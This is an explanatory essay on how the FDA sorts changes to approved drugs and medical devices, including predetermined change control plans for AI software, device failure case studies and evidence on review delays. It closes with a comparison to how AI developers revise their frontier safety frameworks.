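Almost since Congress created the 510(k) in 1976, the FDA has been trying to explain when a change to a cleared device needs new review. Its early advice consisted of broad principles, which could not cover thousands of types of device. Listing every possible change to every device would have filled volumes and soon gone out of date. In its 1997 guidance, the FDA chose flowcharts as a compromise, after two drafts and more than 60 comments on the first.

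The regulation covers changes that "could" significantly affect a device, but by 2010 the FDA was concerned that manufacturers were filing only for changes that actually did, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications*. Under that reading, a company can test a changed device, find no problem and conclude that it has nothing to submit.

In July 2011 the FDA published a draft to replace the 1997 guidance. MedCity News reported that Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said clearer expectations would save companies time and money. The draft listed manufacturing process changes among those that typically needed a new 510(k). The law firm Morgan Lewis warned that the draft could significantly increase the number of submissions, and manufacturers objected strongly for the same reason.

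The FDA reopened the comment period until 28 November (FDA, *Draft Guidance for Industry and Food and Drug Administration Staff*, 2011). According to The Gray Sheet's *CDRH Plans To Redraft Maligned 510(k) Modifications Proposal*, Shuren said the agency had not meant to force companies to file more 510(k)s and planned to revise the draft.

A law enacted on 9 July 2012 required the FDA to withdraw the draft, according to an FDA notice. The agency also had to disregard the draft entirely and report to Congress before issuing new guidance on the subject, according to RAPS. The 1997 guidance stayed in effect in the meantime. Congress did not change the regulation itself, so the legal threshold still contained the word "could".

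While the FDA prepared its report, industry representatives told it that the existing process needed only small adjustments (Medtech Insight, *Industry Says Update To 510(k) Modification Policy Should Emphasize Design Controls*, 2013). The FDA announced the report in March 2014 and invited comments (FDA, 2014). In it, the FDA called the 1997 guidance "a solid foundation" that should remain mostly unchanged (Mezher, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications*, 2016). The agency promised only "targeted revisions" and more reliance on companies' quality systems (BioWorld, *Washington Roundup*).

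The FDA published new drafts in August 2016. *Industry Groups Call for Clarity in New 510(k) Device Modifications Guidance* (Mezher, 2016) reports that manufacturers and trade groups again asked for changes. This time the process continued, and the FDA issued the final versions on 25 October 2017. The agency gave companies no transition period, because it considered the guidance a clarification of what they should already have been doing.

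The 2017 guidance gave manufacturers the structure they wanted, since it keeps the format of the 1997 version and lets companies handle many changes through their quality systems. But the FDA kept its stricter reading of "could". The guidance states that a company must file if its risk assessment shows that a change could have a significant effect, even if tests of the change succeed. Companies still make that assessment themselves, so the FDA's reading matters most when an inspector later examines the letter to file.

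## Can the FDA approve future changes in advance?

Companies often plan changes long in advance. A drug company may intend to switch suppliers next year, and the maker of image-reading software may expect to retrain it every few months. The company can ask the FDA to review a pre-agreed change protocol, which sets out the change, the tests and the results that count as a pass. If the FDA approves the protocol and the change later passes the tests, the company can make it with a lighter filing or none.

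With a protocol, the FDA judges whether the tests are good enough before the company runs them. The company also commits to its pass marks before it has any results, so it can't choose marks that its product happens to meet.

### Protocols for drugs

Under the regulation in the eCFR, a company can submit a protocol that specifies the tests, studies and acceptance criteria for a particular type of manufacturing change. The FDA calls this a comparability protocol and issued guidance on these protocols in 2022. The company can include the protocol in its original application or file it later as a PAS. Once the FDA approves the protocol, the change may qualify for a lower reporting category, because following the protocol reduces the risk of harm.

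The regulation already treats some changes this way. For example, a company can extend a drug's shelf life and report it only in the annual report if it has tested production batches for the full period under an approved protocol.

The Q12 guideline describes the process in two steps. Suppose a company sells several injected drugs in vials with the same rubber stopper and wants to use a different rubber. The change would normally need a PAS if the new material might add impurities to the drug. In the first step, the company submits a protocol that compares the two stoppers, assesses the risks and lists the tests with a pass mark for each. It also proposes a reporting category for the eventual change, such as a CBE-30. The FDA reviews both before the company carries out the protocol.

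At step two, the company runs the tests. If the results meet every criterion, it sends them to the FDA in the agreed filing and, in this example, can start selling the vials 30 days later.

If a result misses its criterion, the company can't make the change under the protocol and has to use the ordinary category. It can still argue that the result is harmless, but it must do so in a PAS and wait for an answer.

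New information can also rule out the lighter filing. Before making the change, the company should check that its original risk assessment still holds. If the company has since learned that the new rubber reacts with a similar drug, the agreed category no longer applies, and it follows the usual rules or consults the regulator. Q12 allows minor unplanned adjustments if the company can justify them, but a significant one, such as changing the order of the manufacturing steps, needs its own filing.

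Q12 excludes any change that the company could evaluate only with new data on safety, efficacy or how the drug behaves in the body. These include some changes to a drug's formula and new impurities that require clinical or animal studies. The exclusion is sensible because a clinical study may raise questions that neither the company nor the regulator expected, whereas they can agree on a limit for an impurity in advance.

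A company that uses a protocol for a single change has to file twice instead of once. It still gains time if the FDA reviews the protocol while the company is preparing the change. It saves more time by using one protocol repeatedly or for several products, as Q12 allows where the risks are similar. If ten drugs come in the same kind of vial, one long review could replace ten.

### The law on device plans

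Advance agreement makes a bigger difference for cleared devices, because they have no intermediate filing between a new 510(k) and a letter to file. The FDA proposed a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for AI software in 2019, and Congress authorised these plans for devices in December 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a company does not need a PMA supplement, or a new 510(k) for a cleared device, if the change is consistent with an approved plan.

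Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may clear a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any such change", so a company can't get an inadequate device onto the market by promising to improve it later. The planned changes must also leave the device substantially equivalent to the one it was originally compared with.

The U.S. Code also requires a company that compares its product with another company's device in a 510(k) to use the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a change that the FDA had never examined in its finished form could become the standard for the next product. The updated version can serve as a comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

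### What a plan contains

The main guidance on these plans is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers devices that include AI. The agency reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The 2025 version still recommends that a plan have three parts.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the company expects from it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. They might include retraining the software on more data or making it work with another brand of scanner. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every customer will get the same version, and whether people or software will make the updates. The FDA will consider plans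 for software that updates itself, but suggests that companies set clear limits on how far it can change.

All the changes must stay within the device's intended use. They should generally also stay within its indications for use, because the FDA has difficulty judging in advance whether a device would be safe and effective for other conditions or patients.

The second part is the modification protocol, which explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The company must keep test data separate from training data, since a model can score well on cases it has seen without being any better on new ones. The company compares each new version with the latest version and with the original device, which serves as a fixed baseline like the one for the infusion pump in the previous section.

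The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the software will work less well for some groups of patients. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect if the company makes all of them.

When an update follows the plan, the company records it in its quality system and updates the label if necessary. Under a drug protocol, the FDA still receives the test results, but under a device plan, it may not learn of an update until the company's next submission. That submission should summarise earlier updates, and the FDA does not intend to review them again.

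The arrangement depends heavily on the company's own testing and records. The FDA must refuse a plan for a high-risk device if the company's manufacturing controls violate the quality rules. For a cleared device, it can withhold clearance only if the violations are substantially likely to create a potentially serious risk to health.

### Changing the plan itself

If a company could lower the pass marks in its own plan, the plan would not restrict it. The FDA treats the plan as part of the authorised device and expects that changing it will generally require a new submission. It recommends that the company send a version with the edits marked, and says it will focus on the parts that have changed most. An AI developer that sets rules in advance for revising its safety policy would also need to decide who could change those rules.

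Q12 is more lenient about drug protocols. A company that replaces a test with one at least as good would normally only notify the regulator, while a more significant change may need approval. FDA regulation requires a PAS for changes to an approved protocol, although the agency can lower a reporting category through guidance.

A device that departs from its plan would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. The FDA can ask a court to stop the sales, or it can have the devices seized.

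### Retraining an X-ray reader

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Under its plan, the company can retrain the software on new X-rays to catch more misplaced tubes.

The FDA's example leaves the performance figures blank, so the numbers here are made up. The company tests each update on 1,000 X-rays with a misplaced tube and 2,000 with a correctly placed one. The plan sets a limit for each group, and the whole 95 percent confidence interval, shown in brackets, has to fall within the limit.

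| Measure | Limit in the plan | Cleared version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes flagged | At least 88% | 85% | 91% (89.1–92.6%) | 94% (92.4–95.3%) |
| Correct tubes flagged by mistake | At most 12% | 10% | 9.5% (8.3–10.9%) | 13% (11.6–14.5%) |

Update A meets both limits, so the company can release it without a new 510(k). Update B catches more misplaced tubes than Update A but fails because it flags too many correctly placed ones. Under the FDA's guidance, the company records the failure and does not release the update.

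The company may think update B is better overall, since missing a misplaced tube is worse than raising a false alarm. It could be right, but false alarms also take up places at the front of the queue, so radiologists might reach some misplaced tubes later. Under the plan, the company can't settle that trade-off alone. It can submit update B for review, or retrain the software and try again.

A company that tries again after a failed test gets another chance to pass by luck. If 20 inadequate versions each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed. Results for versions of the same software are not independent, so the real figure would differ, but repeated testing on the same X-rays still makes a lucky pass more likely. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too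 much about the data.

The guidance also lets a company repeat a failed test if the company finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when, for example, a computer fault has corrupted some of the images, but it also gives the company some room to explain away a bad result.

An unplanned change falls outside the plan even if the updated software performs well. In the FDA's example, the company trains the software to detect a collapsed lung as well, and the new function is as accurate as the old one. It still needs a new submission because the plan did not include detecting collapsed lungs. A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the company uses a different method. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, and the update needs a new submission because the company judged the results against a different reference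 standard from the one in its protocol.

### A real update

Fibresolve is AI software that analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a plan for later changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. Staff from Fibresolve's maker, Imvaria, took part in the study. The company added a second AI model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of this information is missing, the software uses the first model.

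The update had to identify more than 30 percent of patients with the disease and correctly rule it out in more than 80 percent of those without it. It could not be more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version on either measure. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The update identified 37 of them, and the first version identified 34. The update correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188 for the first version.

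The update met the limits, but the improvements were small enough to be due to chance. The 10-point margin was also generous, because the first version found only 41 percent of cases. An update could have missed almost a quarter of the cases the first version found and still been acceptable on that measure. The 300 patients came from the study that supported the original authorisation, so the results are weaker evidence of how the update would perform elsewhere than a test on new patients would be.

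Even so, the case shows that a plan can cover larger changes than retraining the same model on more scans. Imvaria added new inputs and a different type of model.

### How many devices have a plan

Few companies have used this option. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 devices they found, or 5.4 percent, had a plan. The FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

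The figure is low partly because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024. Companies may also hesitate to add anything that could complicate the first review, as some drug companies did with established conditions. Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that the barriers were still unidentified.

The researchers also checked what was reported about each plan. They found a list of modifications for 90 percent of the plans, a modification protocol for 83 percent, a scheme for notifying users for 74 percent and an impact assessment for 72 percent. Of the notification schemes, 30 percent involved contacting users directly, while 70 percent used changes to the label or instructions, so a doctor who doesn't reread them could easily miss an update.

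There is less evidence on whether plans save time. The trade publication Citeline reported in *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* that it was hard to see whether the plans were delivering the efficiencies companies wanted.

The FDA's separate guidance on plans for all types of device was still a draft in May 2026. The following month the agency published a regulation for one type of AI software. The eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* covers software that measures features in medical images. It requires makers to document the planned changes and how they will test them, and to assess the risks. The label must disclose the plan and include a version history. Much of what the general guidance only recommends is therefore binding for these devices.

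### Too vague or too narrow

A plan that promises to "improve performance using new data" could cover almost any change, leaving a reviewer little to assess. The EU's AI Act also lets providers describe future changes in advance and avoid a new assessment when they make them, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law does not specify how much detail the description needs.

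The FDA insists that the planned changes be specific. Its draft guidance for all devices tells companies to limit a plan to a few changes they can test, rather than list everything they might do, according to the law firm King & Spalding. If the FDA and the company can't resolve the problems with a plan, the agency can authorise the device without it.

This deals with vagueness fairly well, but the more precisely a company describes its future updates, the more likely it is that an unforeseen one will fall outside the plan. The FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The company retrains it to work better and discovers that it can now predict instability before it begins. The company needs a new submission to advertise this ability, which could be more valuable than the planned improvement.

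Plans are also of little use for urgent repairs. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists several kinds of change that don't suit a plan under the draft for all devices: fixes for safety problems and recalls, new patient populations, and most changes that may need new clinical data. A company that discovers a dangerous fault therefore has to follow the ordinary rules, including deciding whether the repair needs a new 510(k).

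## How well has the sorting worked?

The tiers can fail by letting a harmful change reach patients after too little review, or by making a useful change wait for a review it does not need. Injuries and recalls leave public records, so there is more evidence about harmful changes than about delays, most of it on devices. The evidence about delays comes mainly from drug companies, which have an interest in showing that they are long.

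### The Olympus duodenoscope

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass down the throat to the top of the small intestine, often to treat a blocked bile duct. Hospitals clean and reuse these scopes, but bacteria can survive in the crevices around the elevator, a small lever at the tip that steers other instruments. In earlier scopes, the channel that holds the elevator's wire was open. Olympus sealed it in the TJF-Q180V model, judged that the redesign did not need a new 510(k), and began selling the scope in the United States in 2010.

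If the seal on the redesigned channel leaks, it can trap fluid where no brush will reach. The redesign could still easily pass for an improvement, since a sealed channel should keep fluid out. Under the FDA's 1997 guidance, Olympus itself decided whether to submit the change for review, and no reviewer examined the new design or its cleaning instructions before hospitals used them.

The scope was later implicated in three years of outbreaks of bacteria that resist some of the strongest antibiotics. Hundreds of patients in the US and abroad fell ill or died, according to Citeline's *FDA Clears Redesigned Olympus Duodenoscope As Olympus Readies To Replace Old Scopes*. The FDA disclosed only in early 2015 that the scope had reached the market without clearance, according to Newmarker, an editor at the trade publication Qmed. By then Olympus had submitted a 510(k), and the agency let it keep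 selling the scope during the review. As part of that review, Olympus issued new cleaning instructions in March 2015, this time validated by tests.

According to Dworetzky (2016), Olympus recalled the scope in January 2016 to change its design, two days after a US Senate report on the outbreaks. The Los Angeles Times had found that the company knew of possible design problems in mid-2012 and had not told officials or American hospitals. Olympus later pleaded guilty to three criminal counts and was fined $80 million. The FDA described that case as one about missing reports of infections in Europe in 2012 and 2013, and the charges did not concern the missing 510(k).

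Olympus put the change in the wrong category, and about five years passed before the public knew. The late review led to better cleaning instructions, so an earlier one might have done the same. It is much less certain that a 510(k) in 2010 would have prevented the outbreaks. The FDA would have compared the new scope with older ones that were also hard to clean, and might have accepted the sealed channel.

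Contamination continued after the FDA cleared the redesigned scope. Medtech Insight's *Sen. Murray Prods Duodenoscope-Makers On Continued Contamination Issues* reports that a senator later asked three manufacturers whether sealed-channel scopes were still safe, because the FDA had found high rates of contamination. In *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety*, the FDA calls the design of these scopes a key reason they are hard to clean and encourages hospitals to move to models with disposable parts. Olympus has offered to replace the TJF-Q180V with a newer model free of charge.

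### The Sprint Fidelis heart lead

An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and corrects it with an electric shock. It does both through a lead, a thin wire that runs through a vein into the heart. If the lead breaks, the defibrillator may shock a patient who doesn't need it or fail to shock one who does.

Medtronic applied for approval of its Transvene lead system in 1992. After the FDA approved it, the company used supplements to get a series of thinner leads approved. In November 2003 it applied to sell the Sprint Fidelis, which was about a quarter narrower than its predecessor, the Sprint Quattro. Both dates come from *In re Medtronic, Inc. Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2009).

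Medtronic submitted this change to the FDA, which reviewed the four Fidelis models as 180-day supplements, the category for significant changes that don't need substantial clinical data, and approved them on 8 June 2004. The FDA's *PMA Final Decisions Rendered for June 2004* (2004) describes each approval as being for "the addition of a polyurethane overlay". This one-line summary doesn't show how closely the reviewers looked at the rest of the lead, but a doctor who read it would not have learned that the FDA had approved a thinner lead.

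Patients began to suffer painful and unnecessary shocks. Robert Hauser and his colleagues at the Minneapolis Heart Institute found that the Fidelis was more likely to fracture than other leads, and told Medtronic and the FDA. In May 2007 Medtronic applied to change the lead's design and manufacture, and the FDA approved the changes in July. On 15 October the company stopped selling the Fidelis and told doctors not to implant any more. By then doctors had implanted about 268,000 Fidelis leads, 172,000 of them in the United States, according to the FDA.

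At the time of the recall, Medtronic and the FDA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of the leads had fractured. Medtronic reported that fractures might have contributed to five deaths, according to an alert titled *Sprint Fidelis® Defibrillation Leads, manufactured by Medtronic* (2007). *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance*, a meta-analysis with longer follow-up, pooled studies covering 1,265 lead failures and found that the Fidelis failed at a rate of a little over 2 percent a year, compared with less than half a percent for leads that had not been recalled. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Medtronic Sprint Fidelis Lead* (2007) puts the recall in the most serious class and gives the cause as "Device Design".

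Patients who sued made more damaging claims, alleging that Medtronic had tested the lead too little and knew that its welding method was likely to cause failures. They also said that in 2007 the company told the FDA only that the changes would make the lead more "robust", without mentioning the fractures. No court decided whether these claims were true. The district court assumed they were, as it had to at that stage, but dismissed the case because the device statute expressly overrides state requirements that differ from the FDA's. An appeals court agreed in 2010, with one judge dissenting in part.

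The patients also objected that Medtronic kept selling the original lead after the FDA approved the modified one. Judge Loken (2010), writing for the appeals court in *In re Medtronic*, answered that the FDA had not prohibited those sales, so state law could not prohibit them either. Approval of a supplement allows a company to start selling a new version, but does not by itself make the company stop selling the old one. When the new version fixes a dangerous fault, the FDA needs a recall to stop sales of the old one.

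Unlike the duodenoscope, the Fidelis reached patients after the FDA had reviewed and approved it. The failure was therefore in the evidence or the review, and a rule that sent more changes to the FDA would not have helped. A panel-track supplement, which requires clinical data, might have helped, but a lead that breaks after a year or two in the body can easily pass a six-month trial.

### The Eprex anaemia drug

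Eprex is a version of the hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the US, mainly for patients with kidney disease or cancer. It originally contained albumin, a protein from human blood, to keep the hormone stable. In the late 1990s European regulators worried that ingredients from human blood might transmit the human form of mad cow disease. In 1998 the company replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a synthetic stabiliser.

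Over the next few years, some kidney patients who injected Eprex under the skin developed antibodies against it. The antibodies also attacked the patients' own hormone, so their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells and they came to depend on transfusions. Doctors had very rarely seen this condition, pure red cell aplasia, in patients taking such drugs.

Some researchers have proposed that polysorbate 80 drew substances out of the syringes' rubber stoppers and that these substances provoked the immune system. Others blame poor storage or clumping of the protein. The company began coating the stoppers, and regulators told doctors to give kidney patients the drug intravenously instead. Cases then fell sharply, but it is hard to tell how much each measure helped because they came close together.

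Nobody had treated the new formula as a minor change. Regulators wanted the albumin removed, and they reviewed the new formula before patients received it. The tests compared the old and new formulas as products, and the reaction was too rare for a clinical trial of ordinary size to detect. Eprex is therefore better evidence for monitoring patients after a change, and for recording which version each patient received, than for reviewing more changes, for which it is poor evidence.

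### Studies of modified devices

The three cases were chosen because they went badly, so they cannot show how often the sorting fails. Several studies have looked at larger numbers of high-risk devices, for which the FDA publishes a list of every supplement.

*FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted every approval of a pacemaker, defibrillator or similar implant from 1979 to 2012. There were 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. About 37 percent of the supplements changed the device's design. An original approval typically stayed in use for 15 years through successive supplements.

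These numbers show a limit of the approved baseline. It stops unreviewed changes from adding up, but not reviewed ones, because every approved supplement creates a new baseline. After 50 supplements, the device on sale may have little in common with the one the company originally tested in patients, even if every step was reasonable.

Rome and colleagues also found that of 64 supplements approved through the 180-day route between 2010 and 2012, 15 (23 percent) included new clinical data from patients. The FDA may still have been right to approve the other 49, since laboratory tests may be enough for a new battery or connector. The researchers did not track patients' outcomes, so they could not say whether devices with new clinical data were safer.

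The clinical data behind panel-track supplements are often weak. Zheng, Dhruva and Redberg (2017), in *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Used for US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, examined the 83 studies behind 78 panel-track supplements that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2015. For 71 of the supplements, the company relied on a single study. Only 45 percent of the studies randomly assigned patients to treatments, and 30 percent were blinded, meaning that at least some of those involved did not know who received which treatment. About 81 percent of the main outcomes were surrogates, such as a laboratory measurement that stands in for whether patients live longer or feel better.

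Some of this is unavoidable, because surgeons know which device they are implanting and a sham operation can be unethical. The size and length of the studies are a bigger concern for a fault like the one in the Fidelis. The median study had 185 patients and followed them for 180 days. If a faulty lead fractured in 2 of every 100 patients a year, a study of that size and length would have about two fractures on average, and a 45 percent chance of one or none. The FDA could cover part of this gap by requiring further studies after approval, and it did so for 29 of the 78 supplements.

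Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, looked for a link between device changes and harm. They tracked supplements and recalls through the end of 2021 for all 373 high-risk devices that received an original approval between 2008 and 2019. The FDA approved 10,776 supplements for these devices. Two-thirds were 30-day notices or the 135-day supplements that can follow them, and only 1.2 percent were panel-track. Companies recalled 97 of the devices at least once, and 20 of those had a recall in the most serious class.

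Dubin and colleagues report that each additional supplement filed for a device per year was associated with a 28 percent higher risk of a recall and a 32 percent higher risk of a serious one. They warn that their study cannot prove that the changes caused the recalls. A heavily used device may have more of both, because the company has more reason to improve it and there are more patients in whom a fault can appear. A company that discovers a fault may also file several supplements to fix it, in which case the fault led to the supplements. The researchers also used the square root of the number of supplements in their model, which makes it harder to say how much one more filing adds to the risk.

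Recall rates are also a poor way to compare the tiers, because the FDA uses premarket approval, the stricter review, for devices that can do more damage when they fail. Earlier research that Dubin and colleagues cite found that these devices have three times the recall risk of those cleared through a 510(k).

The study's most useful evidence on the sorting may be its findings about design changes. The FDA handled 61 percent of them as real-time supplements, the category for minor changes, and 38 percent as 180-day supplements. Yet design was the most common cause of recalls, behind 29 percent of all recalls and 53 percent of the most serious ones. The Riata, a defibrillator lead made by St Jude Medical, reached the market through a real-time supplement. The company recalled it in 2011, and researchers have linked it and the Fidelis to multiple deaths.

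This suggests that the FDA or the companies may be calling too many design changes minor. Testing that would require knowing how many of the recalled designs came from a supplement rather than the original application, and the public records rarely include this information. In 2010, for example, the FDA approved a "design change to the pump end bend relief region" of the HeartMate II heart pump. In 2012 the pump had a serious recall because bend reliefs, the parts that keep its tube from kinking, were coming loose. The FDA's recall database doesn't mention the earlier change. A reader can guess that the two are connected, but most recall descriptions are too brief to support even a guess.

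### Changes that wait for years

In the United States, a drug company usually gets an answer on a major manufacturing change within four months, according to the FDA's review figures. The wait can be much longer when the company sells the drug in many countries and each regulator has to approve the change. *A Global Industry Survey on Post-Approval Change Management and Use of Reliance* (Deavin, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) reports that approval can take as long as three to five years.

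All nine of the survey's authors work for drug companies, including GSK, Novartis and Roche. They took the three-to-five-year figure from two earlier publications rather than measuring it in their survey. They attribute the delay to differences between countries' requirements and to other factors, including the time companies need to prepare documents and answer regulators' questions, so the companies themselves account for some of the delay.

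The earlier publications contain real filing data. One covers more than 790 manufacturing changes that Pfizer submitted in 97 countries between 2016 and 2020. In 63 percent of those countries, it took at least two years to reach a 90 percent probability that the regulator had approved a change. In 15 percent, it took at least three years. These figures describe the slowest cases, since regulators would have approved many changes well before the 90 percent mark. They make a three-year wait for the last country believable, but are weaker evidence of how often a company waits five years.

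The other publication covered more than 145,000 changes that 18 companies made in 156 countries between 2019 and 2021. Only one national regulator approved every change within six months. In 33 countries, more than half of the changes took longer than that, which implies that in most of the countries at least half took six months or less.

Getting a change approved everywhere can take several years even if no single regulator takes that long. Suppose a company wants to replace the supplier of an ingredient in a drug it sells in 60 countries. Some regulators will want proof that a larger agency has already approved the change, so the company files in waves. The last approval may arrive three years after the first. Until then, the company has to make the drug both the old way and the new way and keep the stocks apart, or delay the change everywhere. Meanwhile, it may begin filing for other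 changes to the same drug.

Deavin and colleagues' own survey helps separate the effect of the tiers from the effect of slow or differing regulators. In spring 2023, they asked industry experts how 28 countries would treat four common changes and how long approval would take. They left out the US, the EU and Japan because the survey was about regulators that have adopted international standards more recently. They compared the answers with the categories and review times of the EU and the World Health Organization. The table shows how the results for ordinary drugs compare with the EU's categories and times.

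| Change | How the EU treats it | Countries that matched in both category and time |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten a specification | The company makes the change and reports it; under 1 month | 3 of 28 |
| Widen a specification | Approval first; 3–6 months | 8 of 28 |
| Change how the active ingredient is made | Approval first; 3–6 months | 8 of 28 |
| Make the finished drug at a new site | The company notifies the regulator and waits a fixed period; 1–3 months | 1 of 28 |

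Most countries put tightened specifications in a stricter category than the EU did, so a company that wanted to hold its drug to narrower limits often had to request approval and wait for it before making the change. The sorting causes this delay, and it is hard to see how patients benefit from it.

For changes to how the active ingredient is made, by contrast, most countries agreed with the EU that the company needs approval first, but many took between six months and more than 18 months to give it. Because the countries already agree on the tier, they need more reviewers rather than a different tier for this change. Alternatively, they could rely on another regulator's assessment, which about a third of them had done at least once.

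All nine of the surveyed countries that belong to the ICH had some form of risk-based categories by 2023, compared with half of a smaller group in 2020. Companies still named long and unpredictable review times as their main problem in these countries, so adopting tiers does little to shorten the wait if the regulator lacks the staff to review the changes that still require it.

Where a regulator has no working lower tier, minor changes wait in the same queue as major ones. Rodriguez and De Lucia (2021), in *A Proposal of a Combined Convergence Regulatory Strategy Applied to Post-approval Changes*, looked for data from 14 Latin American regulators and found usable data from four. Only Brazil's figures separated minor changes from major ones. Elsewhere, a change that needed only a notification in the country where the company made the drug could be held up until the local regulator approved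 it. In Mexico, a trade association counted 441 changes awaiting approval, about as many as the regulator had been approving in a year.

Both authors work for Sanofi, which would benefit from the faster approvals they recommend. But their figures come from the regulators' websites, and some are unremarkable. Costa Rica took 73 days on average to assess a change to an ordinary drug, 13 more than its rules allow. That is faster than the FDA's four-month goal for a major change, although the Costa Rican average includes simpler changes.

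The survey has weaknesses besides who its authors work for. Experts in each country agreed on a typical approval time based on experience and company data, but the researchers didn't ask regulators for their own figures. They also didn't examine what the slow reviews achieved. A regulator that takes a year may occasionally find a real problem, and that benefit should be weighed against the harms of the delay. The companies say that long waits increase the risk of shortages, which is plausible, but they don't say how many shortages faster approval would have prevented.

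### Mistakes that nobody has counted

The FDA relies largely on inspections to find changes to cleared devices that companies should have reported but didn't. In March 2025, for example, it sent a warning letter to Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors for people with diabetes, after inspectors found that the company had changed a material in its sensors without a new 510(k). The FDA said the sensors with the new material were less accurate, which matters because patients use the readings to decide how much insulin to inject.

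The inspectors caught that change through the company's records. The Olympus scope's missing 510(k) became public only after patients had fallen ill. Warning letters show that companies misclassify changes and that inspections sometimes reveal it, but not how often this happens. An increase in letters one year might mean that companies made more mistakes, or only that the FDA inspected more companies.

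The studies of supplements cover only changes that companies reported, so they do not fill this gap. If a company documents a device change in a letter to file when it should have reported it, the change appears in no public database. The company may never reconsider that decision if the change causes no obvious injuries. Even when injuries occur, doctors may blame the operation or the patient's illness, and a recall notice may list only a design fault as the cause.

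Nobody can say what share of the changes that companies kept internal should have gone to the FDA, or whether that share has risen or fallen since the agency revised its guidance in 2017, because there is no good published count of these mistakes. There is also no good published count of the 510(k)s that companies submitted unnecessarily for modified devices. The FDA could estimate both by drawing random samples of letters to file and of these 510(k)s, then asking its reviewers to judge each change without seeing the company's conclusion.

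## How are AI safety policies revised now?

AI developers write their own frontier safety frameworks and decide how to revise them, whereas drug and device companies follow the FDA's rules for changing approved products. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that affect framework revisions, but these laws mainly govern when a developer must disclose a revision.

### Who approves a revision

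Version 3.4 of Anthropic's AI safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), took effect on 8 July 2026. Under this version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board of directors approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but doesn't need its agreement. The trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

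Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its safety policy on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a change log. The public may therefore learn of a change only on the day it takes effect. The log lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026, usually with reasons for the changes. The company also posts marked-up copies of some revisions.

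According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic (2026)), Anthropic disclosed several lapses when it replaced the first version of its safety policy in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, which the new version extended to six months. Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company had to agree that it was justified in relaxing a deadline it had missed.

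In another lapse, Anthropic replaced some test tasks named in its policy without revising the policy. It later said the old text was ambiguous about whether a revision was necessary. This resembled the drug industry's confusion over what is binding.

OpenAI's procedure gives more power to its chief executive. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year.

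The passage on updates in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no deadline for publishing a new version. Version 2 does include a change log with 12 entries and a section explaining the reasons for the changes. According to the log, OpenAI added AI self-improvement as a risk it tracks closely, moved the risk of persuasion out of the framework and gave less priority to safety drills. Someone who read only the new text could easily miss what OpenAI had removed.

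Google DeepMind also decides for itself when to revise its Frontier Safety Framework. It announced new versions in February and September 2025 in blog posts that described the main changes, and neither version needed outside approval.

### A security requirement narrowed before a release

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which amended a footnote about security. At the time, the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it included a standard for preventing theft of the model. Eight days after the revision, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

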